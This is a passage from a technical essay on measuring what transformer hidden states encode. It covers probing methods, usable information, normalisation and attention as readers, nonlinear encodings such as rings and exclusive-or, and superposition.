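This is consistent with the best straight line classifying two-thirds of the points correctly, because the information extracted also depends on how the reader turns a position into a probability. The line $a = 1$ just touches the inner circle. A sixth of all points lie beyond it, all of them on the outer circle, and 60% of the points on the near side are on the inner circle. A reader that could assign any probability to each side would have no uncertainty about the points beyond the line and 0.97 bits about each of the rest. The average is 0.81 bits, so this reader extracts 0.19 bits. A logistic reader can't do this because its probability has to keep changing with distance from the line, which makes its wrong predictions more confident for outer points further on the wrong side.

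Now take the MLP whose four ReLU neurons add up to $s = |a| + |b|$, setting aside the normalisation that comes before it in a real block. A logistic output centred on the threshold of 1.7 gives

$$p(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(s - 1.7)}}$$

where $k$ sets how steeply the probability changes. With $k = 10$, no point has a penalty above about 0.08 bits, so the reader extracts at least 0.92 bits. With $k = 20$ it extracts more than 0.99. As $k$ grows the amount approaches 1 bit without ever arriving, which is why the definition uses an infimum instead of a minimum. With a cap on the size of the weights, the class would get slightly less than 1 bit.

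| What the reader computes | Bits extracted |
|---|---|
| One weighted sum, then a logistic output | 0 |
| Whether $a$ exceeds 1, with any probability for each side | 0.19 |
| Whether $\lvert a\rvert$ exceeds 1, with any probability for each side | 0.46 |
| $\lvert a\rvert + \lvert b\rvert$, then a logistic output | up to 1 |
| Any function at all | 1 |

In the third row, an MLP writes $|a|$ and $|b|$ to separate outputs. The ring fails the frozen version there, but $|a|$ still provides nearly half of the information. If the MLP instead writes $|a| + |b|$ to the hidden state, a linear reader in the next block can extract up to 1 bit, up from zero.

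Subtracting a linear reader's score from a nonlinear reader's score works perfectly for detecting the ring's nonlinear encoding, but with a poorly suited linear reader, a linear encoding can look nonlinear. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) makes a similar comparison using accuracy instead of bits. It trains a small MLP to correct the hidden state before the output layer reads it, subtracts the accuracy of the logit lens alone, and calls the difference the probe gap. The paper takes a large gap as a sign of nonlinear encoding. But the logit lens uses the output layer's weights, which suit the last hidden state. If the information lay along a direction that the output layer doesn't use, the logit lens would miss it and the MLP would find it, even though the encoding was linear. Comparing the MLP with the best linear correction would show whether the gap came from nonlinear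 encoding or from this mismatch.

### Four principles for choosing a probe

The definition does not specify which class to use. In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) sort the main ways of choosing one into four principles.

Pimentel and colleagues propose measuring how much information a component could use by building a probe with the same architecture as that component. They call this the architectural bottleneck principle and offer it as an alternative to three other principles. The linearity principle, which they trace to Alain and Bengio, recommends linear probes on the grounds that a network's purpose is to make information linearly separable for its final layer. Under the maximum information principle, a probe should be as complex as necessary to extract everything the hidden state contains. Under the easy-extraction principle, which comes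 from Hewitt and Liang's work on control tasks, a probe should be as simple as possible without sacrificing performance.

Each of the older principles is a poor guide to what a later layer can read. Linear probes suit the final layer, which is linear apart from the step that produces probabilities, but most hidden states feed attention heads and MLPs, which are nonlinear. The maximum information principle has a worse problem, because Pimentel and co-authors argued in 2020 that the hidden states of a model like BERT contain as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence does. If so, a perfect probe would give the same result at every layer, and that result would describe the sentence rather than the network. Looking for information that is easy to extract is sensible, but probes vary in simplicity, and this principle does not use the network's structure to decide how simple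 a probe should be.

The architectural bottleneck principle limits a probe by giving it the same architecture as the network component being studied. Two rival approaches are special cases of it. The probe is linear if the component is a final linear layer, and it can extract everything if the component can. Following the principle means estimating usable information for the architecture version of the criterion. A probe with a powerful component's architecture may still be able to fit arbitrary labels, so the principle does not solve every problem with flexible probes.

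### Syntax trees and attention heads

Pimentel and colleagues tried their principle on attention heads, the only components of a transformer that have access to several words at once. The variable to extract was a sentence's syntax tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. They used three language models, BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, which produce a hidden state for every word.

An attention head computes a score for each pair of words by multiplying their hidden states by two weight matrices, $K$ and $Q$, and taking a dot product:

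$$\alpha_{ij} = (K h_i) \cdot (Q h_j)$$

It then converts the scores into positive weights $w_{ij}$. The attentional probe does exactly the same, with fresh matrices of the same size as the model's own, and the probability it gives a tree is

$$q(\text{tree} \mid h) = \frac{\prod_{(i,j) \in \text{tree}} w_{ij}}{\sum_{\text{all trees}} \prod_{(i,j) \in \text{tree}'} w_{ij}}$$

The numerator multiplies the weights of all the links in the tree. The denominator adds up that product over every possible tree on those words, so that the probabilities sum to 1. There are too many trees to list, but the matrix-tree theorem gives the sum directly. Pimentel and colleagues kept the language model's weights fixed and trained only $K$ and $Q$, then measured usable information in the hidden states at every layer. For comparison, they estimated the mutual information with a much more powerful parser.

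| Model | Best layer | Usable by an attention head | Estimated mutual information | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 7 | 28.0 bits | 31.2 bits | 90% |
| RoBERTa | 9 | 25.5 bits | 31.2 bits | 82% |
| ALBERT | 7 | 27.7 bits | 31.2 bits | 89% |

The English sentences averaged 15 words, so 31.2 bits is about 2 bits per word. Results for Basque, Turkish and Tamil followed the same pattern, although the Turkish sentences were shorter and contained only about 15 bits of syntactic information.

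Two comparisons help to interpret the table. One was a probe with $K$ and $Q$ forced to be equal, which makes the score between two words the same in both directions. This probe, which resembles the popular earlier structural probe, extracted at most 23 bits in English, 5 fewer than the full attentional probe got from BERT. The symmetric probe therefore underestimates what an attention head can read, because real heads have no such restriction. The other was an untrained model with BERT's architecture and random weights. Most of the syntax could not be extracted from its hidden states. If those states preserve the sentence, their mutual information with the syntax is the same as in trained BERT, so the difference comes from the format, which training changed into one that attention heads can use.

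The probe differs from a real head in one way. The experimenters apply the formula for a tree's probability to the attention weights afterwards, and nothing in BERT adds up products over all possible trees. Strictly, the 28 bits are what one can get from the weights of a well-chosen head plus this calculation.

Pimentel and colleagues then replaced the probe's weights in the same formula with those computed by BERT's own trained heads, and scored each head by the share of words it attached to the right parent. No head's weights strongly resembled syntax trees. So a head of this design could extract most of the syntax from BERT's hidden states, but no single head in BERT does so in its attention weights. The encoding of syntax therefore passes the architecture version of the criterion and fails a frozen version in which the chosen output is one head's attention weights.

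It is less clear how much that failure matters. Pimentel and colleagues point out that each head might rely on a different part of the tree. An adapter that combined several heads' weights could detect this. They describe the usable information as an upper bound on what the component actually extracts, and leave open how tight the bound is.

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) attempts to measure the remaining gap. It defines available information as the mutual information between the right answer and the hidden state, and used information as the mutual information between the right answer and the model's output. It calls the ratio of used to available information "routing efficiency". Available information defined this way includes answers stored in formats that no later layer could read, so a low ratio could mean either that the remaining layers failed to use a readable answer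 or that they had no readable answer to use. The paper also estimates both quantities with lower bounds, using the model's error rate for used information and a probe for available information, and the ratio of two lower bounds can be too high or too low.

### Subtracting what was already there

A large amount of usable information in a layer doesn't show that the network did anything to produce it. For instance, a probe could get much of what it learns about a word's part of speech from the word alone. A common remedy is to train a second probe on a baseline, such as the vectors the model assigns to words before it looks at their context, and subtract its score from the first probe's. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Conditional probing* that this can undervalue a layer. Suppose a layer encodes only what the word itself leaves open, such as whether "record" is a noun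 or a verb in a given sentence. Most words are unambiguous, so a probe on this layer would do worse than a probe on the baseline, and the subtraction would give a negative result even though the layer encodes information the baseline lacks.

Their alternative, conditional probing, gives the baseline to both probes. One probe sees the baseline $B$ and the hidden state together, and the other sees the baseline and a vector of zeros. The difference between them estimates

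$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to Z \mid B) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid B, h)$$

which is how much the hidden state improves the best predictions of a class that already has the baseline. By definition this can't be negative, and a layer loses no credit for dropping what the baseline contains.

Hewitt and colleagues used linear probes throughout, and the table gives their results in bits for the two upper layers of ELMo.

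| Property | Plain subtraction, layer 1 | Plain subtraction, layer 2 | Conditional, layer 1 | Conditional, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

Part-of-speech information seems to drop by a fifth from layer 1 to layer 2 when measured by plain subtraction, but the drop is about half as large with conditional probing. Across RoBERTa's twelve layers, the part-of-speech information that context supplies stays usable much deeper than earlier work had suggested. Most of the information that fades is available from the word alone. For named entities and sentiment, conditioning on the baseline did not change the trend.

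Conditional probing measures what a layer has added, which isn't quite what the criterion requires. If the baseline contains a random bit and the hidden state contains the answer flipped whenever that bit is 1, the hidden state alone carries no information about the answer, but an MLP that also has the baseline can extract all of it. A later block receives only hidden states, so it can't recover the answer that conditional probing finds unless those states still carry the baseline.

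The amount that a layer could add also depends on the data. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained transformers to combine the results of several studies, which requires inferring how much the studies really differ. He then moved them to data in which those differences mattered less and were harder to infer. The conditional gain for a key quantity in the calculation, measured with linear probes as a share of variance explained, fell from 0.58 to 0.31. This drop could suggest that the network's representation had deteriorated, but the most that the full input could add to the baseline had also fallen, from 0.62 to 0.33. The hidden states provided about 95% of what was available in both cases. A number of bits or an $R^2$ is therefore hard to interpret without an estimate of how much there was to extract.

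### Why a trained probe gives only an estimate

The definition of usable information refers to the best function in the class, and nobody can search a whole class. In practice researchers train one probe by gradient descent and treat its average penalty on new examples as an estimate of $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid h)$. Pimentel and colleagues split that measured penalty into four parts:

$$\text{measured penalty} = H(Z \mid h) + \epsilon_1 + \epsilon_2 + \epsilon_3$$

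$H(Z \mid h)$ is the uncertainty that would remain for an ideal predictor. The term $\epsilon_1$ is the extra loss from restricting the class of predictors, which is the effect the experimenter wants to measure. The term $\epsilon_2$ is the extra loss from imperfect training, caused by too little data or an optimiser that stopped at a poor solution. The term $\epsilon_3$ comes from using a finite test set and should be close to zero if the test set is large.

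Imperfect training makes a reader class look weaker than it is. It can also inflate the estimate of usable information, because estimating the variable's entropy without the hidden state often requires a trained model too. Pimentel and colleagues estimated this entropy for syntax trees by giving their probe the positions of the words in place of the hidden states. If that model is worse than it should be, the estimates of both the entropy and the usable information are too high. The figure of 31.2 bits depends on trained models in the same way, so the shares of 82 to 90% are less precise than they look.

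The ELMo results contain a small sign of this kind of error. In theory, conditional probing can never give a lower figure than plain subtraction, because a probe with both inputs can always ignore the baseline. But for sentiment at layer 1, conditional probing gave 0.17 bits and plain subtraction gave 0.18. The discrepancy must come from training or from the finite test set.

Xu and colleagues bound the error that comes from estimating with a finite sample. If the penalty for any prediction in the class has a fixed upper limit, then with high probability the estimate from $N$ samples is off by at most the sum of two terms. One depends on the richness of the class, and the other shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. For many common classes, the first term shrinks at the same rate. Mutual information has no comparable guarantee for high-dimensional data, where Xu and colleagues note that its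 popular estimators have large errors. The guarantee depends on having found the best function in the class for the samples. This is realistic for linear probes, whose training problem has no bad local minima, but there is no such assurance for a large network. In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) measured usable information with a fine-tuned language model, and they acknowledge assuming that the trained model is the best one.

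The estimate is therefore less reliable for larger readers. A single attention head is small, and Pimentel and colleagues expect training to come close to the best one. For a class as rich as the whole of BERT, they expect $\epsilon_2$ to outweigh $\epsilon_1$, so the measured number would mostly reflect how well the training went. The same problem arises when the reader consists of all the remaining layers and their weights are trained.

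## What one transformer block can read

The MLP that separated the two circles took its input straight from the hidden state, without the normalisation that comes before each part of a real block and before the output layer. Write $n_i$ for the normalised state of token $i$ at the moment a given part takes it as input. The parts then compute

$$s_{ij} = (Q n_i)\cdot(K n_j), \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}, \qquad \mathrm{Attention}_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, O V n_j$$

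$$\mathrm{MLP}_i = W_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}} n_i + \theta), \qquad p_i = \mathrm{softmax}(U n_i)$$

The capital letters are matrices and $\theta$ is a list of constants, all set by training. An attention head uses $Q$ and $K$ (the query and key matrices) to compare tokens, and $V$ and $O$ (value and output) to move information between them. The output layer $U$ scores every word in the vocabulary, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities, just as a head turns $s_{ij}$ into $w_{ij}$.

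### Dividing out the length

Language models use two main kinds of normalisation. Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, describe LayerNorm, the kind in GPT-2 and Pythia, as three steps. It removes the part of the vector that points along $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$, rescales what remains to length 1, and multiplies by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates. RMSNorm, the kind in the Llama models, skips the first step:

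$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\;\frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

The skipped step makes little difference in practice. Gupta and colleagues ran a million tokens of Wikipedia through seven models and found that the hidden states have, on average, no component along $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$. The normalization then multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale, and LayerNorm also adds a learned constant, but an MLP's matrices and constants could do the same.

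Normalisation gives the same result when $h$ is doubled, so it discards the vector's overall length. The learned scales can't restore that length, because they are the same for every token and the length varies between tokens.

Suppose the state consists only of the two coordinates $(a, b)$, with "no" at radius 1 and "yes" at radius 2. RMSNorm puts both circles on the same circle of radius 1.41, and nothing that reads the normalised state can tell them apart. Now add a third coordinate $z$ that always equals 1. The length of the state is $\sqrt{1 + 1} = 1.41$ for "no" and $\sqrt{4 + 1} = 2.24$ for "yes", and normalisation gives:

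| | Radius before | $z$ before | Radius after | $z$ after | $\lvert a\rvert + \lvert b\rvert$ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | 1 | 1 | 1.22 | 1.22 | 1.22 to 1.73 |
| "Yes" | 2 | 1 | 1.55 | 0.77 | 1.55 to 2.19 |

No fixed threshold on $|a| + |b|$ works any more, including the old one of 1.7, because the two ranges overlap. But the test $|a| + |b| > 1.7z$ still separates the answers without error. Normalisation multiplies both sides by the same positive number, so the larger side stays larger. An MLP can compute the difference between the two sides with five neurons, four for $|a| + |b|$ and one for $z$. The network can therefore read an encoding by length after normalisation only if the state also contains something to compare the length with.

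The table also shows that after normalisation, $z$ alone gives the answer, since it is 1.22 for "no" and 0.77 for "yes". A linear reader that extracted zero bits from the raw ring can now read the answer perfectly, because normalisation has turned the constant coordinate into a measure of the length of the other coordinates. This shortcut is unlikely to work in a large model. If the rest of the state has a length of 20, moving from the inner circle to the outer one changes the total length by less than 0.4%, while ordinary differences between tokens change it by much more. The comparison with $1.7z$ doesn't have this problem.

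A later component can sometimes recover a variable stored purely as length, because each component adds its output to the un-normalised state, as the formulas in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) show. Suppose the state is $(a, b, 0)$ and an attention head adds $(0, 0, 1)$ by copying a fixed vector from the first token of the text. The head has no access to the radius, but the MLP in the same block receives $(a, b, 1)$ and can read it. Whether a length encoding passes the test therefore depends on whether the reader is a single component or the whole block.

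Experiments on trained models roughly fit this picture. In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Sai Teja (2026) displaced the hidden states of Pythia-410M by a set distance in eight consecutive layers, either by changing each vector's length or by turning it in a random direction. With a displacement of 5, against typical lengths of 15 to 25, changing the length raised the prediction loss by 0.70 and turning the vector raised it by 3.76, from a baseline of 4.11. If length had no effect on later layers, changing it would not have raised the loss. It probably has an effect because stretching a state changes its size relative to what later blocks add.

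On a test of whether the model prefers "the dogs run" to "the dogs runs", the order was reversed. Changing the vector's length lowered accuracy from 89.5% to 69.1%, while turning the vector lowered it only to 87.9%. In TinyLlama, which uses RMSNorm, changing the length did about five times more damage to the loss at small displacements. The experiments used 281 sentences, 200 sentence pairs and five random seeds, so I would not rely much on the details, but the results do rule out treating length as irrelevant. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports that scrambling the direction of one large component of the state disrupts a model far more than shrinking that component.

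Damage from changing the length doesn't show that the length encodes anything in particular. Vardhan and Sai Teja also trained probes for parts of speech, which scored 82.3% on the full vector, 81.6% on its direction alone and 29.7% on its length alone, where guessing would give 16.7%. In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026), the best probe for syntax trees recovered 77.6% of the links between words from raw states and 77.4% from normalised ones. For grammar, at least, a probe loses very little accuracy when it takes the same normalised input as the block.

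According to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), the length of the hidden state grows exponentially from layer to layer in several models. Once written, a ring and its reference coordinate therefore shrink by the same factor after each normalisation. The sign of $|a| + |b| - 1.7z$ stays correct, but a later layer needs larger weights to produce an output of the same size.

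### Comparing tokens and copying between them

An attention head's score $s_{ij}$ is bilinear, meaning that when the state of either token $i$ or token $j$ is held fixed, the score is a weighted sum of the other state's coordinates. For a given query, the head can therefore rank other tokens only by a linear readout of their normalised states. When both states vary, the score contains products of their coordinates, which no linear reader of a single state can compute.

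Suppose two tokens each name a day, stored as a point on a circle. With suitable weights, the attention score is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the points, so the head measures how far apart the days are without recovering either angle. Or suppose each token stores a yes-or-no value as $+1$ or $-1$ along some direction. The product of the two values is $+1$ if they match and $-1$ if they differ, which is the comparison the pairs task requires.

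A head can also compare a token with itself, and then the score is a quadratic function of one state. Take a text of two tokens, where the second token's state is $(a, b, 1)$ and the first token has nothing in those coordinates. Normalisation multiplies the second state by some positive number $\lambda$. If $Q$ leaves the three coordinates alone and $K$ multiplies $z$ by $-2.5$, the second token's score with itself is

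$$\lambda^2 (a^2 + b^2 - 2.5)$$

which is negative on the inner circle and positive on the outer one. Its score with the first token is zero. Scaling up $Q$ pushes the attention weight on itself towards 0 for "no" and towards 1 for "yes", and if $V$ and $O$ then copy $z$, the head writes the answer along a single direction. A single head, with no MLP, can read the ring. In a longer text the other tokens would compete for the attention weight, so this is a demonstration of capacity and not a likely design.

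The value-output path can read much less, because once the weights $w_{ij}$ are fixed, the head's output is a linear function of the states it copies from. If $V$ and $O$ preserve the plane of the ring, the receiving token gets a ring, which poses the same problem for any linear reader but can be read by that token's MLP.

### Thresholds and the exclusive-or

Each neuron in an MLP computes one weighted sum and applies a threshold to it, and $W_{\text{out}}$ then takes weighted sums of the results. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* points out that a layer contains only as many linear probes as it has neurons, even though the state before it could store exponentially more features that a linear probe could read. It concludes that each layer does more than extract individual features.

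The exclusive-or is the standard example of something that a single neuron can't extract. Suppose the state stores two numbers $u$ and $v$, each either $+1$ or $-1$, and the variable is whether they differ. The four possible states form the corners of a square, with "same" at two opposite corners and "different" at the other two. The best straight line gets three of the four right. A logistic reader extracts zero bits if the four are equally common, by the same argument as for the ring, because each corner has the same answer as the corner opposite. Two neurons are enough:

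$$\mathrm{ReLU}(u + v) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-u - v) = |u + v|$$

The quantity $|u + v|$ equals 2 when the values match and 0 when they differ. If a constant coordinate $z = 1$ is available, normalisation doesn't change the result of the test $|u + v| > z$, because the test compares relative sizes.

Normalisation can even replace the ReLU. *On the Nonlinearity of Layer Normalization* (Ni, Guo and colleagues, 2024) puts one class at $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ and the other at $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$. It rotates the square by 45 degrees so that the first two points lie on a vertical line, then replaces every point's height with the constant 0.5. The first class collapses to $(0, 0.5)$ and the second becomes $(\pm 0.71, 0.5)$. Rescaling each point to length 1 changes the heights to 1 and 0.58, so a linear reader can separate the classes. The constant coordinate revealed the ring in the same way. The method needs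 a linear layer in front to isolate the relevant coordinates, whereas a transformer block normalises the whole state first.

Ni and colleagues also proved that a network three neurons wide, made only of linear layers and normalisation, can fit any labelling of $m$ points if its depth grows in proportion to $m$. Normalisation therefore greatly increases what many blocks together can decode, even though it adds little to what one block can.

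An exclusive-or is easy to read, which is a problem for the architecture version of the criterion. Suppose a state stores 1,000 yes-or-no features, each along its own direction. They form 499,500 pairs, and an MLP with the right weights could extract the exclusive-or of any one pair. The architecture version would count all of these exclusive-ors as encoded, although the network may never have combined most of the pairs. The frozen version counts only the combinations that the trained MLP computes.

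Under this test, a variable that the MLP computes from $u$ and $v$ looks the same as one that an earlier layer stored as their exclusive-or. I don't see how readability alone could separate unpacking a stored variable from computing a new one, because both are the same arithmetic on the same state.

### Scores for words

The output layer is linear up to the softmax, and the logarithm of the ratio between two words' probabilities is

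$$\log \frac{p(\text{yes})}{p(\text{no})} = (U_{\text{yes}} - U_{\text{no}}) \cdot n$$

which is again a single weighted sum of the normalised state. If the network has to choose between these two words, the output layer is no better at reading the ring than any other linear reader.

The output layer can do better with more words. The model's most likely word is the one with the largest weighted sum, which is also how a linear classifier identifies all seven days on a circle. Suppose a language has four words for "yes", whose scores are $a$, $-a$, $b$ and $-b$, and one word for "no", whose score is $1.2z$. On the inner circle no "yes" score exceeds 1, so "no" scores highest. On the outer circle at least one "yes" score is 1.41 or more, so a "yes" word scores highest. Rescaling multiplies all five scores by the same factor, so it doesn't change which is highest. What the output layer can read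 therefore depends partly on which words count as the same answer.

### Must features be linear to pass through linear maps?

Since the value-output path and the output layer are both linear, one might expect them to force the whole network to encode its features linearly. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, try to prove something like this. They call a feature communicable if it takes the same value in more than one context, and if a weighted sum of what passes through a linear interface gives its value. For the output layer, the second condition is

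$$\phi^{\top} U h(c) = g(f(c)) \quad \text{for every context } c$$

where $f(c)$ is the feature's value in context $c$, $\phi$ is a fixed list of weights and $g$ turns the value into a number. "France" and "the country of the Eiffel Tower", for example, are two contexts that express the same feature. The theorem is that every communicable feature occupies a linear subspace of the hidden state, and that this subspace is the same in every context.

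To prove this, let $w = U^{\top}\phi$, so the weighted sum becomes $w^{\top} h(c)$. If two contexts have the same feature value, then $w^{\top} h(c_1) = w^{\top} h(c_2)$, so the two states can differ only in directions perpendicular to $w$. Saurez and colleagues then split each state into a part relevant to the feature and a remainder perpendicular to $w$, and take the subspace spanned by the relevant parts.

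The conclusion is nearly contained in the definition. A communicable feature is defined as one that a fixed weighted sum recovers, and a fixed weighted sum reads along a fixed direction. The theorem doesn't explain why a network's features should be communicable. Contrary to the paper's claim, the split in the proof also isn't unique, because one can move any vector perpendicular to $w$ from the remainder to the relevant part without violating the stated conditions. If the relevant part has to lie along $w$, the subspace is always just the line through $w$. Otherwise, it can be much larger than the feature needs.

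The theorem excludes little, as the ring shows. Assuming that $g$ has to give different numbers for different values, the ring is not communicable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. But the ring still occupies a fixed subspace, its plane, in every context. Staying within a fixed subspace is a much weaker property than being readable by a weighted sum.

The theorem also covers only some of a block's readers. It does not treat MLPs as readers, and Saurez and colleagues acknowledge that features which work through query-key comparisons may behave differently. MLPs and query-key comparisons are the parts of a block that can read the ring and the exclusive-or.

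If a state contains a feature with strength $\alpha$ along a fixed direction $d_f$, LayerNorm moves the feature to another fixed direction and changes its strength to $\alpha / \sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the state's coordinates. The only exception is a feature along $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$, which LayerNorm removes. A linear encoding therefore still has a fixed direction after LayerNorm, but its exact amount is lost. A block could compute from one weighted sum whether a temperature was above or below zero, but to recover the number of degrees it would need a reference coordinate, as it does for the ring.

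Their experiment with a nonlinear reader is more informative than the theorem. They trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, with an MLP in place of the usual linear output layer. They also trained a linear probe on the same hidden states, without letting its training affect the network. On held-out problems, the MLP reached about 95% accuracy and the linear probe about 20%. Guessing among the 97 possible answers would give about 1%, so the probe did better than chance but far worse than the MLP.

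In this run, the network's number embeddings had no circular structure. In some runs with other random seeds, the network arranged the numbers on circles, as earlier work on modular arithmetic would suggest, and the linear probe also succeeded in exactly those runs. Saurez and colleagues conclude that a linear reader forces a network to encode its answer linearly, while a nonlinear reader allows a linear encoding but does not require it.

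The experiment is good evidence for the second half of that conclusion. It also provides a trained transformer whose hidden states fail a linear test but pass the frozen version of the criterion, because its trained MLP outputs the right answer. The accuracy figures can't show whether those states held the answer in a folded form or only held well-prepared inputs that the MLP then divided, which is the same question that the exclusive-or raises. Saurez and colleagues don't report how many runs ended up with each kind of encoding.

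The tests also covered language models, using a probe that needs no training on examples. It takes the direction of each class name, such as "mammal", from the model's own states and assigns a description to the class name it best aligns with. In LLaMA3-8B, the best attention head correctly classified 84% of animals and 52% of emotional sentences, with six classes in each task. Picking the best of many heads inflates these numbers. They support the modest claim that some features have directions that hold across contexts, which is already part of the weak reading of the linear representation hypothesis.

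### The price of undoing a compression

If readers can unfold nonlinear encodings, networks might still avoid them because of the cost. *Toy Models of Superposition* makes this case in an appendix, with a scheme that packs two numbers $x$ and $y$, each between 0 and 1, into a single number $t$:

$$t = \frac{\lfloor Zx \rfloor + y}{Z}$$

The brackets round down to a whole number, and $Z$ is an integer that sets how finely the scheme records $x$. With $Z = 3$, $x = 0.4$ and $y = 0.6$, rounding $3 \times 0.4 = 1.2$ down gives 1, so $t = 1.6/3 \approx 0.533$. Multiplying $t$ by 3 recovers 1.6, whose fractional part is exactly $y$ and whose whole part places $x$ between 1/3 and 2/3. Rounding makes sudden jumps, which a ReLU network can only approximate with steep slopes. But even with $Z$ as low as 3 and slopes as wide as 0.1, the scheme had a smaller average squared error than linear alternatives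 such as keeping one number or storing the average.

Elhage and co-authors nevertheless doubted that models would use such schemes widely. A model would have to decompress the values before computing with them, and the researchers expected gradient descent to have trouble lining up the compressing and decompressing layers. They also estimated that the scheme would need 12 neurons for each unit of $Z$, so it would start to beat linear compression at 36 neurons in total.

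That estimate allows two neurons for every straight segment in each of three functions. A construction by hand needs fewer. With $Z = 3$ there are two steep slopes, and two ReLU neurons make one slope, so compression takes four neurons. Decompression takes four more, because the same slopes serve for both $x$ and $y$. Adding one neuron to carry $y$ and one to carry $t$ brings the total to ten. The slopes still work after normalisation if each threshold is a multiple of a reference coordinate. This construction doesn't address their worry about learning, which seems to me the stronger one.

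If a feature has its own direction, any neuron in the next layer can pick it out. *Toy Models of Superposition* calls such features "linearly accessible". If two features are encoded together nonlinearly, one MLP has to separate them before a neuron in a later block can select either. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) similarly argues that complex nonlinear encodings are likely to take multiple layers to decode. One MLP is enough to decode the ring and the exclusive-or.

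Later work has mostly studied a milder kind of compression. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving each its own direction, at angles close to 90 degrees, so that reading one feature picks up faint traces of others. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) shows that compressing and decompressing need not be separate stages. Let $C$ be a matrix that compresses $m$ on-off features into a smaller state $x$, let $D$ be a matrix that approximately recovers them, and suppose the network needs to rearrange the features with a matrix $P$. It can multiply the state by

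$$T = C P D$$

and $T$ is only as large as the compressed state. The network decompresses, rearranges and compresses again in one multiplication, and never holds the $m$ separate features anywhere. Some error remains, and a threshold can remove it if few features are on at once. A reader that expected to see the decompressed features in some later layer would find nothing there, though each feature would still be readable from the compressed state.

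Errors like these can add up. *The Persian Rug* (2024) reasons that networks working on superposed features must do at least one of four things: compute without first separating the features, separate them over several layers, compute only simple functions, or correct errors as they go. It has been hard to establish whether training finds such solutions. An earlier toy network that seemed to compute more ReLU functions than it had neurons turned out not to be computing in superposition. *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) retrains a version of that network with a loss that penalizes large errors more heavily, and argues that the retrained network does compute in superposition.

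These results weaken the claim that decompression has to come first, but they concern features that each have their own direction, so they are only indirect evidence about rings or about packing two numbers into one. *Toy Models of Superposition* left open whether models can use nonlinear representations effectively. The clearest positive case in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) comes from GRUs, which can store tokens by magnitude instead of direction. A standard GRU doesn't normalise its state before reading it, so it can use absolute magnitudes directly, whereas a transformer block would need something in the state to compare them with.

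## The next block or all the remaining layers

Blocks beyond the next one can also read a hidden state through the residual stream. For example, an attention head ten blocks later can use what an early block wrote, and so can heads processing later tokens. Whether an encoding passes the test can depend on which of these components the test includes.

### Four definitions of "downstream"

Under the narrowest definition, only the heads and the MLP of the next block count. A broader one includes any single later component (a head, an MLP or the output layer) that takes the hidden state directly from the residual stream. A third includes all the remaining layers working in sequence, up to the model's prediction at the same token. The widest definition also includes the computation at later tokens, where heads can attend to the state and each word the model has generated becomes input for everything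 after it.

An attention head at a later token can only compare the state with its own token or copy a linear function of it, so a ring is still a ring when it reaches that token, where the MLP can read it.

A frozen next block can also give a false positive, because its output includes an unchanged copy of its input. A weighted sum of the output therefore recovers every linearly encoded variable, even one that no head or neuron in the block responds to. To find out whether the block reads a variable, the experimenter has to exclude this copy and examine only what the block's heads and MLP write.

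### What all the remaining layers could compute

Suppose the reader class $\mathcal{R}_\ell$ contains every function of $h_\ell$ that the remaining layers could compute under some choice of weights. Each member is a chain $g_L \circ \dots \circ g_{\ell+1} \circ g_\ell$, where $g_m$ is any function that layer $m$ could compute and $g_L$ returns a probability for each value of the variable $Z$.

The trained layer $f^\ell$ is one of the functions that layer $\ell$ could compute. So take any reader $r$ from $\mathcal{R}_{\ell+1}$ and put the trained layer in front of it. The combination belongs to $\mathcal{R}_\ell$, and

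$$(r \circ f^\ell)(h_\ell) = r\big(f^\ell(h_\ell)\big) = r(h_{\ell+1})$$

Its predictions are the same as those of $r$, and so is its average penalty. Whatever the best reader of $h_{\ell+1}$ can achieve, some reader of $h_\ell$ can achieve as well:

$$H_{\mathcal{R}_\ell}(Z \mid h_\ell) \le H_{\mathcal{R}_{\ell+1}}(Z \mid h_{\ell+1})$$

The uncertainty without a hidden state is the same for every class that can express the overall frequencies of $Z$. Subtracting and repeating the argument back to the input $x$ gives an ordering of the usable information, the bits that each class can extract:

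$$I_{\mathcal{R}_0}(x \to Z) \ge I_{\mathcal{R}_1}(h_1 \to Z) \ge \dots \ge I_{\mathcal{R}_L}(h_L \to Z)$$

Usable information under this definition can therefore never rise with depth. Xu and colleagues showed that computation can create usable information, but they held the class of functions fixed. Here the functions in the class have one fewer layer each time the network completes one, which cancels any gain.

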